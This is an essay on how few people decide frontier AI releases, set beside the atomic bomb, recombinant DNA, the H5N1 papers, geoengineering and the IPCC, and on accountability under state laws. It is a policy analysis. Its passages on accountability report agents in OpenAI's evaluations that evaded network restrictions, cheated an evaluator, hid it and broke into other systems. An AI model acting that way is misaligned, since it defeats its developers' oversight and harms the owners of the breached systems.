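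Researchers also disagree about which papers belong to a field. For *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering* (2014), Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues searched the Web of Science database for papers on deliberately altering the climate and found about 530 publications up to the end of 2011. An earlier study that used the same database lacked at least 208 of these but included well over a hundred that they had missed. A gap between the Ginis of two fields may therefore reflect only a difference in search terms. A Gini based on papers would also miss the Manhattan Project almost entirely, because its scientists weren't allowed to publish.

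### The atomic bomb

In early May 1945 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, formed the Interim Committee to recommend how to use atomic weapons and what to do about them after the war. OSTI's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, from the US Energy Department's history office, names seven members, while the Nuclear Museum names eight, adding Stimson's assistant George Harrison. Eight is the better count, because the official notes of a July meeting list Harrison among the members and as acting chairman (Interim Committee, 1945).

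Three of the eight, Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, had trained as scientists or engineers, though by then they mainly ran institutions. Four leading scientists of the bomb project, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, formed a Scientific Panel that advised the committee without belonging to it.

The order of events suggests that the panel had less influence over the bomb's use than its fame implies. The committee met the four scientists on 31 May and four industrialists on 1 June, when it agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history, Stimson briefed President Truman on 6 June. The panel's written advice, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, came ten days later. In it, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues wrote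 that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems. The archive copy, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), is marked "top secret" and was one of 12 copies.

Other scientists on the project disagreed but had almost no way to be heard. At the Chicago laboratory, a group of seven led by the physicist James Franck argued for international control of atomic power and for demonstrating the bomb before using it on a city. The chapter of *The Manhattan Project* on the Franck report describes the Scientific Panel as the connection between the scientists and the policy makers. For the Chicago laboratory, that connection was one man, Arthur Compton, who forwarded the report with a covering note about what he thought it had left out. In network terms, Compton had very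 high betweenness, and here it gave him real power because secrecy ruled out any other route.

Scientists had more say over how to use the bomb. When the Target Committee (1945) met in Oppenheimer's office on 10 May, eight scientists and four officers attended. One of the scientists, Joyce Stearns, signed the Franck report a month later. The committee recommended Kyoto as a target, but Stimson, the responsible official, refused, and Nagasaki was added to the list only in late July. Kyoto was the one choice on which a mostly scientific group clearly disagreed with the official in charge.

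Britain was the one outsider with a formal right to refuse. Under a wartime agreement, the United States needed British consent to use the bomb, and Britain gave it on 4 July. A British refusal probably would not have stopped the United States, but it would at least have come from another government with its own scientists on the project.

After the war, Oppenheimer was probably the most famous scientist in America, but he still could not count on officials to listen to him. According to a State Department record from October 1945, he told James Byrnes, then secretary of state, that the United States should already have approached Stalin about the bomb. Byrnes replied that he greatly admired Oppenheimer's scientific achievements but did not believe Oppenheimer knew the facts or had the responsibility.

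### The hydrogen bomb

The dispute over the hydrogen bomb is a better test, because this time the official scientific advisers objected. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its advisers whether it was doing enough. The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired, met on 29 and 30 October and heard from diplomats, intelligence staff and the military. All the members present advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six signed one statement of their reasons, and Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a more strongly worded one.

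In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, calls the opposition unanimous. All eight members present were opposed, but the ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had sent a letter that reluctantly leaned in favor.

This elite was persistent as well as small. Three of the nine advisers (Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant) had belonged to the Interim Committee or its panel four years earlier. If anyone in the period had effective authority without formal authority, it should have been this group. Its members reconsidered the question in December, and none wanted to change the advice.

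In *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949), the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that the problem of whether to develop the hydrogen bomb "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission". It said it ordinarily took full responsibility for developing new weapons after consulting the defence department. Three of its five commissioners could therefore ordinarily decide, but the commission referred this decision to the president because so much depended on it. Three commissioners opposed the bomb and two supported it. Truman consulted the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, and on 31 January 1950 he announced that the work would go ahead.

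Congress could have refused the money. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) had 18 members, nine from each chamber, and its chairman, Brien McMahon, had the staff study the bomb in relation to international control. But McMahon wanted the weapon, so the committee pushed for the same outcome as the president.

Scientists disagreed about the bomb, so politicians did not simply overrule them. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, both eminent physicists, lobbied hard for it. When experts disagree, the official with the right to decide can choose which of them to believe, which weakens the experts as a group even if each has excellent access. The public couldn't follow the debate because the government kept the advisers' report secret until 1974.

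### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists had much more control over their own field, at least for a while. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

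Eleven people signed the call for a pause as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which had no power to forbid anything. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique, so several of the people best placed to break the pause had asked for it. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to it.

An international meeting followed at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) lists five organisers, three of whom had signed the letter. About 140 people attended by invitation, most of them molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and some journalists. Laboratory technicians, environmental groups and people who lived near the laboratories were not represented, although they were among those at risk. The organisers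 also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, which fits Bachrach and Baratz's account of power over which questions come up.

The participants agreed that most of the work could restart under precautions matched to its risk, but that a few experiments should still wait. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published these conclusions in *Science* in June 1975 as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now opposed the restrictions, which shows that the group was less united than its public statements suggested.

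None of this was binding until June 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the researchers it funded. Almost every American laboratory in the field depended on NIH money, so the guidelines covered most of them. A few weeks later, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Within two years, control over these experiments had passed from 11 volunteers to a conference, then to a federal agency and, in Cambridge, to local politicians.

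The guidelines did not bind private companies. Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Companies generally said they would follow the NIH rules voluntarily, and there is no strong evidence that they behaved worse than universities. Still, the pause came just before there was much money to lose, so it is much weaker evidence that scientists with products to sell would have stopped.

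### Transmissible influenza

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led one, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led the other. The experiments had already been done when reviewers considered them, and according to the NIH, which funded both projects, the question was whether and how to communicate the results.

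In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended withholding key details. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* that the reason was that someone might use the data to make and release a highly dangerous virus. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Kawaoka and Fouchier, announced a 60-day pause in this type of experiment, but it lasted about a year.

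The size of that group is a useful check on the arithmetic for an AI slowdown. If each of 39 people independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, all of them would agree less than 2% of the time:

$$0.9^{39}\approx 0.016$$

Yet 39 people did agree. Part of the explanation is that the letter lists only those who signed. But the leading laboratories in the dispute did sign. They depended on the same funders and journals, and they had good reason to expect harsher rules if they carried on. Having many decision-makers is therefore no great obstacle to a pause when they face the same pressure.

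The board met again on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote for communicating Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision. If three of the 12 had voted the other way, the vote would have tied. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka attributes the reversal to a better understanding of the work's value for public health, since his team had explained that viruses already circulating needed few further mutations. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the government had arranged a one-sided meeting. Both accounts could be true, because the members had new information and somebody else had chosen which experts would present it.

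Even a unanimous board could not have decided on its own whether the H5N1 papers were published. Its advice went to the director of the NIH and the health secretary, whose department would then consult the rest of the government (NSABB, 2012). CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* quotes a World Health Organization official who would not comment because those two had yet to respond. The journals *Nature* and *Science* made the final decision to publish, and the Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his paper abroad. It granted one in April, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

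Several bodies could therefore have blocked publication, but all of them became involved late. The NIH was the first body with real leverage, when it funded the experiments. *Appendix B* (2013), a list of official documents by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, dates the US government's policy for overseeing such research to 29 March 2012, the day the board met to discuss work that was already finished. A safety committee that first sees an AI model after training is in much the same position as the board.

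### The inner circle of geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate on a large scale, by removing carbon dioxide from the air or reflecting more sunlight. Climate scientists mostly avoided the subject until the mid-2000s, and critics later said that a small "geoclique" had made it respectable. This accusation is similar to the one about AI but, unlike most such accusations, it has been tested with network analysis.

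For *The Emergent Politics of Geoengineering*, Möller (2019) collected the programmes of 74 workshops and conferences held between 2006 and 2018. The network includes only people who spoke at two or more of them, 94 for 2006–2013 and 108 for 2014–2018. The events had over a thousand speakers in total, according to *The Science and Politics of Climate Engineering* (Ibrahim 2023), a review of the later book version. Möller also interviewed 15 people and observed three large conferences.

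To measure how tightly knit the group was, Möller used a clustering coefficient for networks of people and events:

$$C=\frac{\text{closed 4-paths}}{\text{all 4-paths}}$$

A 4-path exists if A and B spoke at one event and B and C spoke at another. It is closed if A and C also spoke together at a third. The coefficient fell from 0.33 in the first period to 0.26 in the second, so the group became less tightly connected. Möller attributes this partly to carbon removal specialists, who had held their own meetings, joining the group.

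Influence over the flow of ideas, measured by betweenness, also spread out. In the first period, two people stood out, David Keith, a Harvard physicist and policy expert, and Andy Parker, who led a project that introduced the subject to developing countries. In the second period, no one stood out to the same degree. Membership changed too, with only 24 people named on Möller's maps for both periods, about a quarter of those on the later map. This somewhat overstates the turnover, because each period's network leaves out anyone who spoke only once in that period.

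So there was a core of about a hundred regular speakers, and an even smaller one at the beginning. But the method makes a core likely to appear because it starts by removing everyone who spoke only once. It also missed the importance of Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations official. Government officials from several countries told Möller that he had introduced them to geoengineering, but his betweenness was low because his most important contacts were outside the conferences that the network covers. A network of AI conferences or co-authors could easily miss a company's chief lobbyist for the same reason.

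Papers give a broader picture of the field than events do, and they reveal scattered teams rather than the recognisable circle found by studying events. Oldham and colleagues counted 193 publications by 401 authors up to 2013 on reflecting sunlight, the more controversial half of the field. An algorithm sorted the authors into 81 communities, some with only one member. The most prolific organisation, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, contributed to 21 of the publications. Public agencies dominated the funding that authors acknowledged, although only about a third of the papers since 2008 had any funding data.

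Neither finding is strong evidence about who had control. Keith's group at Harvard planned a balloon flight over Sweden to test equipment for an experiment on reflecting sunlight. The flight would not have released any particles, but the group called it off in 2021 after objections from Sámi organisations and environmentalists. Keith was the best-connected person in the early network, so the cancellation shows that centrality was not the same as authority. Governments have met opposition too. In 2019 Switzerland and ten other countries proposed a United Nations assessment of geoengineering, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked it.

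Möller (2023), in *The Emergence of Geoengineering*, argues that the idea of geoengineering spread from a fairly small network into serious policy. Members of this network shaped how officials understand geoengineering, as an imperfect but necessary option that deserves research, and were repeatedly invited to advise on it. This gave them power over the agenda, which leading AI researchers may well have too.

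### Who writes the climate reports

Governments base climate negotiations on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, Corbera and colleagues (2016) studied the people who wrote the fifth assessment's volume on cutting emissions, which had 235 lead authors. They traced where the authors had trained and worked, and mapped which of them had written papers together. American and British institutions dominated the authors' training, and a small number of authors accounted for much of the co-authorship.

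The study's first step, tracing careers, would be worth copying for AI. A list of current employers can make authors from many countries look diverse even if they learned the subject in the same few departments. Researchers could also trace the careers of the people who write AI developers' safety frameworks, if the companies named them.

The IPCC's later author lists are more mixed. For the sixth assessment, the IPCC announced 278 experts from 65 countries for the same volume, although the roles it listed add up to 237. It said that 47% were new to the IPCC and 41% came from developing countries or economies in transition. For the seventh, Carbon Brief's *IPCC's seventh assessment has record high representation from global south* reports that 42% of authors are at institutions in the global south. The 41% and 42% figures don't show a trend, because Carbon Brief covers all three volumes and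 groups countries differently.

A smaller circle produces the scenarios of future emissions that climate models use as inputs. In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, Pielke counted 64 authors and data creators for the newest set and found that 21 of them had co-written at least one founding paper of the three earlier sets. Five had co-written papers for all three, including two of the three current co-chairs. Pielke, a frequent critic of these scenarios, concludes that a very small group has kept its role. The overlap among the co-chairs supports this, but the overall figure is less striking, since two-thirds of the participants had not co-written a founding paper and a specialised field will always keep some of its experts.

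These authors also need the approval of many other people. Governments elect a bureau of 34 scientists, which chooses the authors. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, so in principle a single delegation can hold up a sentence. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, argue that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias the text. If they are right, the approval process is partly a way to influence the text as well as a check on it. The finished report does not oblige any government to cut its emissions.

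### Frontier AI beside the earlier elites

The table compares the cases on the same four questions. M marks an answer measured from a document or a published count, and J marks a judgement.

| Decision | How many decided | Who outside could refuse | Public record at the time | How others could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the atomic bomb, 1945 | 1 president, with 8 committee members and 4 scientists advising (M) | Britain, on paper (M) | None (M) | Official appointment (M) |
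| Building the hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | 1 president, against the advice of 8 scientists (M) | Congress, by withholding money (J) | The announcement, but not the advice (M) | Appointment and security clearance (M) |
| Pausing recombinant DNA work, 1974–75 | 11 signatories, then about 140 participants (M) | Any laboratory willing to ignore the request (J) | Letter and conclusions published (M) | Invitation to the meeting; research itself fairly open (J) |
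| Publishing the H5N1 papers, 2012 | Editors of 2 journals, after 18 advisers voted (M) | The Dutch government by law, the US government mostly by persuasion (J) | Votes and reasons published (M) | Few laboratories had the equipment (J) |
| IPCC report on cutting emissions | More than 200 authors, then governments for the summary (M) | Any government, for the summary (J) | Author lists, drafts and comments published (M) | 47% of sixth-assessment authors were new (M) |
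| Releasing a frontier AI model | 1–4 people (J) | Usually nobody in the US, a regulator in China (J) | Policies published, individual decisions rarely (J) | Few can afford it; 7 developers made the 20 most capable models of 2025 (M) |
| Slowing the whole AI frontier | 5–10 developers, probably with 2 governments (J) | 1–2 developers or 1 government (J) | Public statements, but no negotiating drafts (J) | As for release (M) |

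The decision to release a model looks more concentrated than its closest match, the decision to publish the H5N1 papers. Publication required approval from two journals and at least one government licence, after 18 people outside the laboratories had voted and publicly explained their reasons. At most AI companies, a few insiders can release a model, and outsiders learn their reasons only if the company publishes them. The comparison is slightly unfair to the companies, because the H5N1 papers received this scrutiny only after causing alarm, and most virology papers receive far less.

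Decisions over frontier AI development are less concentrated than decisions over the early US nuclear weapons programme were. In 1945 the US government owned all of the programme's laboratories, factories and bombs, and no other country was close to having a bomb. If the president had refused to approve the programme, it would have stopped for years. If one AI company declines to build a model, several others can probably build something similar within months.

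Ownership makes AI different in kind from the other three fields. Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the bomb and advised on its use, but he did not own it, and Stimson or Truman could ignore him. The H5N1 researchers did not own the journals or the grant money, and the scientists who write the IPCC's summary for policymakers don't run the governments that approve it. At an AI company, the same executive may direct the research, receive the safety advice and approve the release, and in a few companies also control the shareholders' votes. Rosenbacke and colleagues' distinction between building, checking and stopping fits the earlier cases well because different people held those roles, but one person at an AI company can hold much of all three.

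The United States also has no settled way to refer an AI decision to a higher authority. The Atomic Energy Commission normally decided on weapons itself, but it sent the hydrogen bomb decision to the president because it thought the question too large for five commissioners. No American rule requires a company to do the same with an exceptionally dangerous model. The review that Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary. A chief executive might choose to phone the White House, but would keep the right to decide.

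Commercial pressure makes a pause much more expensive for AI companies than it was for the biologists who paused their research in 1974 and 2012, who mainly risked losing credit to a rival. If Anthropic paused for as long as the influenza researchers first announced, it would owe about $2.5 billion in rent for that period on its SpaceX chips alone. It could recover some of this by using the chips to serve customers, but idle training capacity would still be costly, and competitors could use the time to catch up. Rival owners can cooperate on safety, as nuclear power operators do by inspecting one another's plants, but those operators are not competing to build more powerful reactors every few months.

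The evidence also differs in quality, because the number of people who decided was counted in every earlier case but estimated in both AI cases. This is partly because the AI decisions are recent. In 1945 an outsider would have known nothing about the Interim Committee, but governments kept its minutes and later opened the archives, and the General Advisory Committee's report came out after 25 years. A private company has no general duty to keep minutes of a release meeting or ever publish them, so historians may never be able to replace the AI estimates with counts.

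## What concentration does to accountability

Only a small number of people can release a frontier model, but that doesn't settle whether they are accountable. Hundreds of people can make a decision together without answering to anyone, while one person can be made to answer for a decision, as when a court reviews a minister's order.

In an influential 2007 definition, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a board of directors or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a company that publishes a long safety report is accountable only if somebody can question the report and impose consequences for a bad answer.

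The forum also needs some independence from the actor. Meta's directors lack that independence because Mark Zuckerberg can replace them, and OpenAI's Foundation lacks much of it because its board overlaps with the company's. In both cases, accountability suffers more because the same people make and judge the decisions than because few people make them.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. At an AI company, one team might filter the training data, another might choose the safety tests, and a third might classify a worrying incident as minor before a manager approves the release. If the model then causes harm, each can truthfully say that the others contributed. Thompson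 still wanted to judge each official individually, by what they contributed and whether they had a good excuse.

The number of hands matters less than whether any one person could have changed the result. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of this in 2004:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

A person's degree of responsibility is ρ = 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other people who would have had to choose differently before this person's choice settled the outcome. If a board of nine approves a release by five votes to four, each of the five has a responsibility of 1. If all nine vote in favour, four others would have had to switch before any one vote mattered, so each director's responsibility is 1/5. But if a rocket launch needs the agreement of all 20 engineers, each of them could have stopped it, so each has a responsibility of 1.

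A small deciding set and a right of refusal held by many people are therefore two ways to avoid the problem of many hands. The measure doesn't account for what each person knew, which Chockler and Halpern treat separately.

Bovens described four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many hands contributed to an outcome. It can punish the organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each person for their own contribution. Punishing the organisation is the simplest because nobody has to find out who did what, but it works only if the penalty is large enough for the people inside to care.

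### Are a few deciders easier to hold to account?

The argument that concentration helps accountability has four premises:

1. A forum must find out who made a decision before it can question or punish them.
2. Finding them is easier when there are few candidates.
3. A regulator with limited staff can watch five companies closely, but not five hundred.
4. Large companies have more to lose from a fine or a lawsuit, and they can't easily disappear.

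The premise about staff has the best support. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that because few firms build frontier systems, their work is "relatively legible to the law" without a massive expansion of the state. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI developers, assumed that the strictest duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, or roughly 7 to 20 officials per company. But they warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the EU's threshold for computing power. If 300 models did, the unit would have one official for every three models.

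It is easy to identify which company made a decision, but not who within the company made it. The public knows that OpenAI halted a model's rollout in September 2026, but not who there decided to do so. Having five developers instead of fifty doesn't reveal who makes the decisions inside each one.

Liability also becomes fragmented when many organisations build and deploy a system together, as Cen and colleagues point out. For example, a bank might use a model that a software firm has adapted from a frontier developer's, and each of the three can blame the other two. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explicitly leaves developers free to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

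Large developers have more to lose in court, but new laws don't necessarily give injured people a new way to sue. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for breaches of their frontier AI laws. California lets only its attorney general seek penalties, although employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can sue.

Ball would go further and protect some developers from lawsuits that current law allows. Developers could volunteer for oversight by government-licensed private bodies, and in return they would not face ordinary liability claims when customers misuse their models. They could therefore choose who holds them accountable for that misuse, which they can't do in court. Ball expects several private bodies to compete and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a body that needs developers' business still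 has a reason to be lenient.

### Or are they harder to judge?

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. A forum can judge only what it can find out.
2. A few developers hold most of the information about frontier models and employ many of the people who understand it.
3. Governments need these developers, as suppliers, as taxpayers and in competition with China.
4. Developers that a government can't easily replace can bargain for weaker rules.

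Outsiders know less than the companies do, and even people inside a company can miss what matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a case in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The agents also broke into parts of the systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, and an outside regulator would probably have taken longer.

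Having so few developers can also limit what a regulator tells the public. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on serious AI incidents, but only with anonymised and aggregated information. With only about five developers, almost any useful detail might reveal which one was involved, so officials have a reason to leave it out.

The history of the state laws provides evidence of bargaining power. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early draft of a bill that the governor later vetoed, would have required a chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Its successor, SB 53, has no such requirement. In the Legislature, amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept companies' risk assessments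 of internally used models out of public view. California State Assembly staff described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

New York's law changed in similar ways. An early State Senate version required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance, but the final text does not. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalties fell by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

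This is good evidence that the industry has influence, but weaker evidence that concentration is the cause, because industries with thousands of small firms also lobby successfully. Start-ups and investors fought the vetoed California bill alongside some of the largest developers, while Elon Musk supported it. The industry has also lost some arguments. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about audits, yet the audits stayed in the law.

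A developer's bargaining power also depends heavily on whether a rival will step in, as OpenAI did when Anthropic refused the US defence department's terms. A government may be able to supervise all five developers and still have others to turn to if one refuses its terms.

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different parts of Bovens's relation. Concentration makes the responsible company easier to identify, but it can make a full explanation harder to get and consequences harder to impose.

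### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues think that everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI should publicly answer three questions:

- Who inside the organisation can stop a decision, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

To keep companies from replying with general statements of support, Rosenbacke and colleagues set four requirements for an answer. It must name a person with the authority to decide, whom others can question afterwards. It must give the date the arrangement took effect. It must include a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that nobody has.

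OpenAI can partly meet this standard, because it has named who approves releases and who can halt them, and its safety committee has formally requested a delay twice. But the public can't learn much from those two requests without knowing how many releases the committee reviewed, and it also can't tell how often a challenge changed a decision without delaying it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to keep a register of decisions, which an independent supervisor would read in full. The public would see a summary of who owned each decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. Challengers' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely, but anyone who overrode a warning would be named on the record. Each AI agent would also need an entry with a human owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.

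The register would make it much easier to judge people for their own contributions, as Thompson wanted. It could also encourage excessive caution. A surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients, and an executive could choose whatever is easiest to defend. Reviewers would therefore look at whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, and would not punish a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that this would reduce the problem but not remove it, and that some failures won't be traceable to one person. They disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review, which gives them an interest in the idea.

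### Evaluators who can look but not stop

Amodei has used bank supervision as the model for the employee-like access that he and Altman promised outside evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the access but think the comparison fails. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with, and the supervisor has a known series of steps from asking a question to issuing an order that can freeze a product or block a dividend. Access alone doesn't give an evaluator at Anthropic this protection or these powers.

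One proposal is to pay evaluators from a common fund and let one of them halt very large training runs, releases of very capable models, and agents operating outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). That evaluator would not report to the chief executive. Even this might not be enough. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

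The companies can reasonably reply that a developer that lets an outsider halt its training while rivals continue could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, so they would make the stops binding only once a set number of developers had signed up. For now, they ask companies only to publish who holds each power. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has argued that companies should get the engineering right themselves and let independent evaluators question them as financial auditors do.

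The criticism of embedded evaluators is also a little too strong. Bovens's definition of accountability doesn't require the person who investigates to be the one who punishes. Evaluators' access could make a real difference even without a veto if they can publish their findings or take them to an attorney general, though they are closer to consultants if they need the company's permission to do so.

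For the problem of AI building AI, Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish two times for each generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Suppose that a developer finishes a model every b weeks, each review takes c weeks, and m teams work in parallel. After t weeks, the number of unreviewed models is roughly

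$$B=t\left(\frac{1}{b}-\frac{m}{c}\right)$$

as long as the result is positive. With a new model every 8 weeks, 12-week reviews and one team, about two models are waiting after a year. A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still finish four weeks after the next model was ready. Hiring more reviewers is therefore not enough if the developer needs the results before its next step. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to commit in advance to what reviewers must finish before that step can begin.

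### What the law requires

Three American states now have laws on frontier AI. Most of the duties in these laws apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have in effect created a national standard, since developers operate in all three states. Concentration helps accountability here, because a few states can cover most American frontier AI development by regulating a handful of companies.

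| Law | What developers must explain | To whom | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Safety framework, risks of each release and of internal use, critical incidents within 15 days | Public for frameworks and releases; Office of Emergency Services, confidentially, for the rest | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, but incidents within 72 hours, plus ownership | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
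| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Public; the state emergency agency and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice | How the company manages severe risks and allocates responsibility for them | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

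The state laws punish the organisation, not the person who made the decision. They also let each company write much of the standard the state will judge it by. Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework, but it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days (AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company with strict promises can therefore be penalised for conduct that would be legal for a company with vague ones.

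The penalties are tiny for companies of this size. A $1 million fine equals about 35 minutes of the rent Anthropic pays SpaceX for chips. The fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major model, though several violations could add up to more, and a public finding that a company lied about safety might drive away customers or lead to shareholder lawsuits.

None of the three laws requires a company to name the person who approved a release. New York requires companies to name three contacts, but their job is to receive questions from officials. It also requires private companies to list everyone who owns at least 5%, while companies with a publicly traded parent need list only owners of at least 50%. If "interest" in the law means a share of equity rather than votes, Meta would not have to list Zuckerberg, although he controls the company. The gap matters less than it seems because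 federal securities filings already disclose his votes, but disclosures under a law about who is responsible for AI could still omit the most powerful person at a major developer.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to testing who has authority. It requires auditors to assess a company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have been designated and empowered to carry out the company's duties. The law identifies the lead auditor, who must sign the report, but not the person who made the company's decisions. The White House accord also promises external auditors, though nobody can enforce it.

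The Illinois auditors have extensive access, including to unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company chooses and pays them, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience or independence as auditors. A few developers could then depend on a few auditors that would get most of their business from those same developers.

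A yearly audit is also slow. An auditor might have reviewed GPT-5 and its next two updates only after all three were in use, and would have had no power to stop the following update.

The 2026 incident at OpenAI shows how much reporting duties depend on definitions. If an incident causes no death, injury or catastrophic damage, the state laws treat it as critical only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did try to hide what they had done, but lawyers could dispute whether the incident met the other conditions. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, which could have been in July. New York's 72-hour period can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which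 might have been earlier, but New York's law was not yet in force. Any report OpenAI made to California is exempt from the state's public-records law.

The EU code comes closer to requiring companies to disclose who can block their decisions. Signatories must describe how they allocate responsibility for assessing and reducing severe risks. They must also state whether, and through what process, outsiders such as governments influence whether development or release goes ahead. A company could comply by truthfully stating that outsiders have no influence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can also satisfy the AI Act in other ways. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

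The Act itself gives the Commission much stronger sanctions than the American states have. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. A recall would remove a model only from the European market and only after its release, but it would let a body outside the company stop the company from offering a model there. Rosenbacke and colleagues would still ask which official can order a recall and whether anyone has tested the procedure.

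## Does a small circle think alike?

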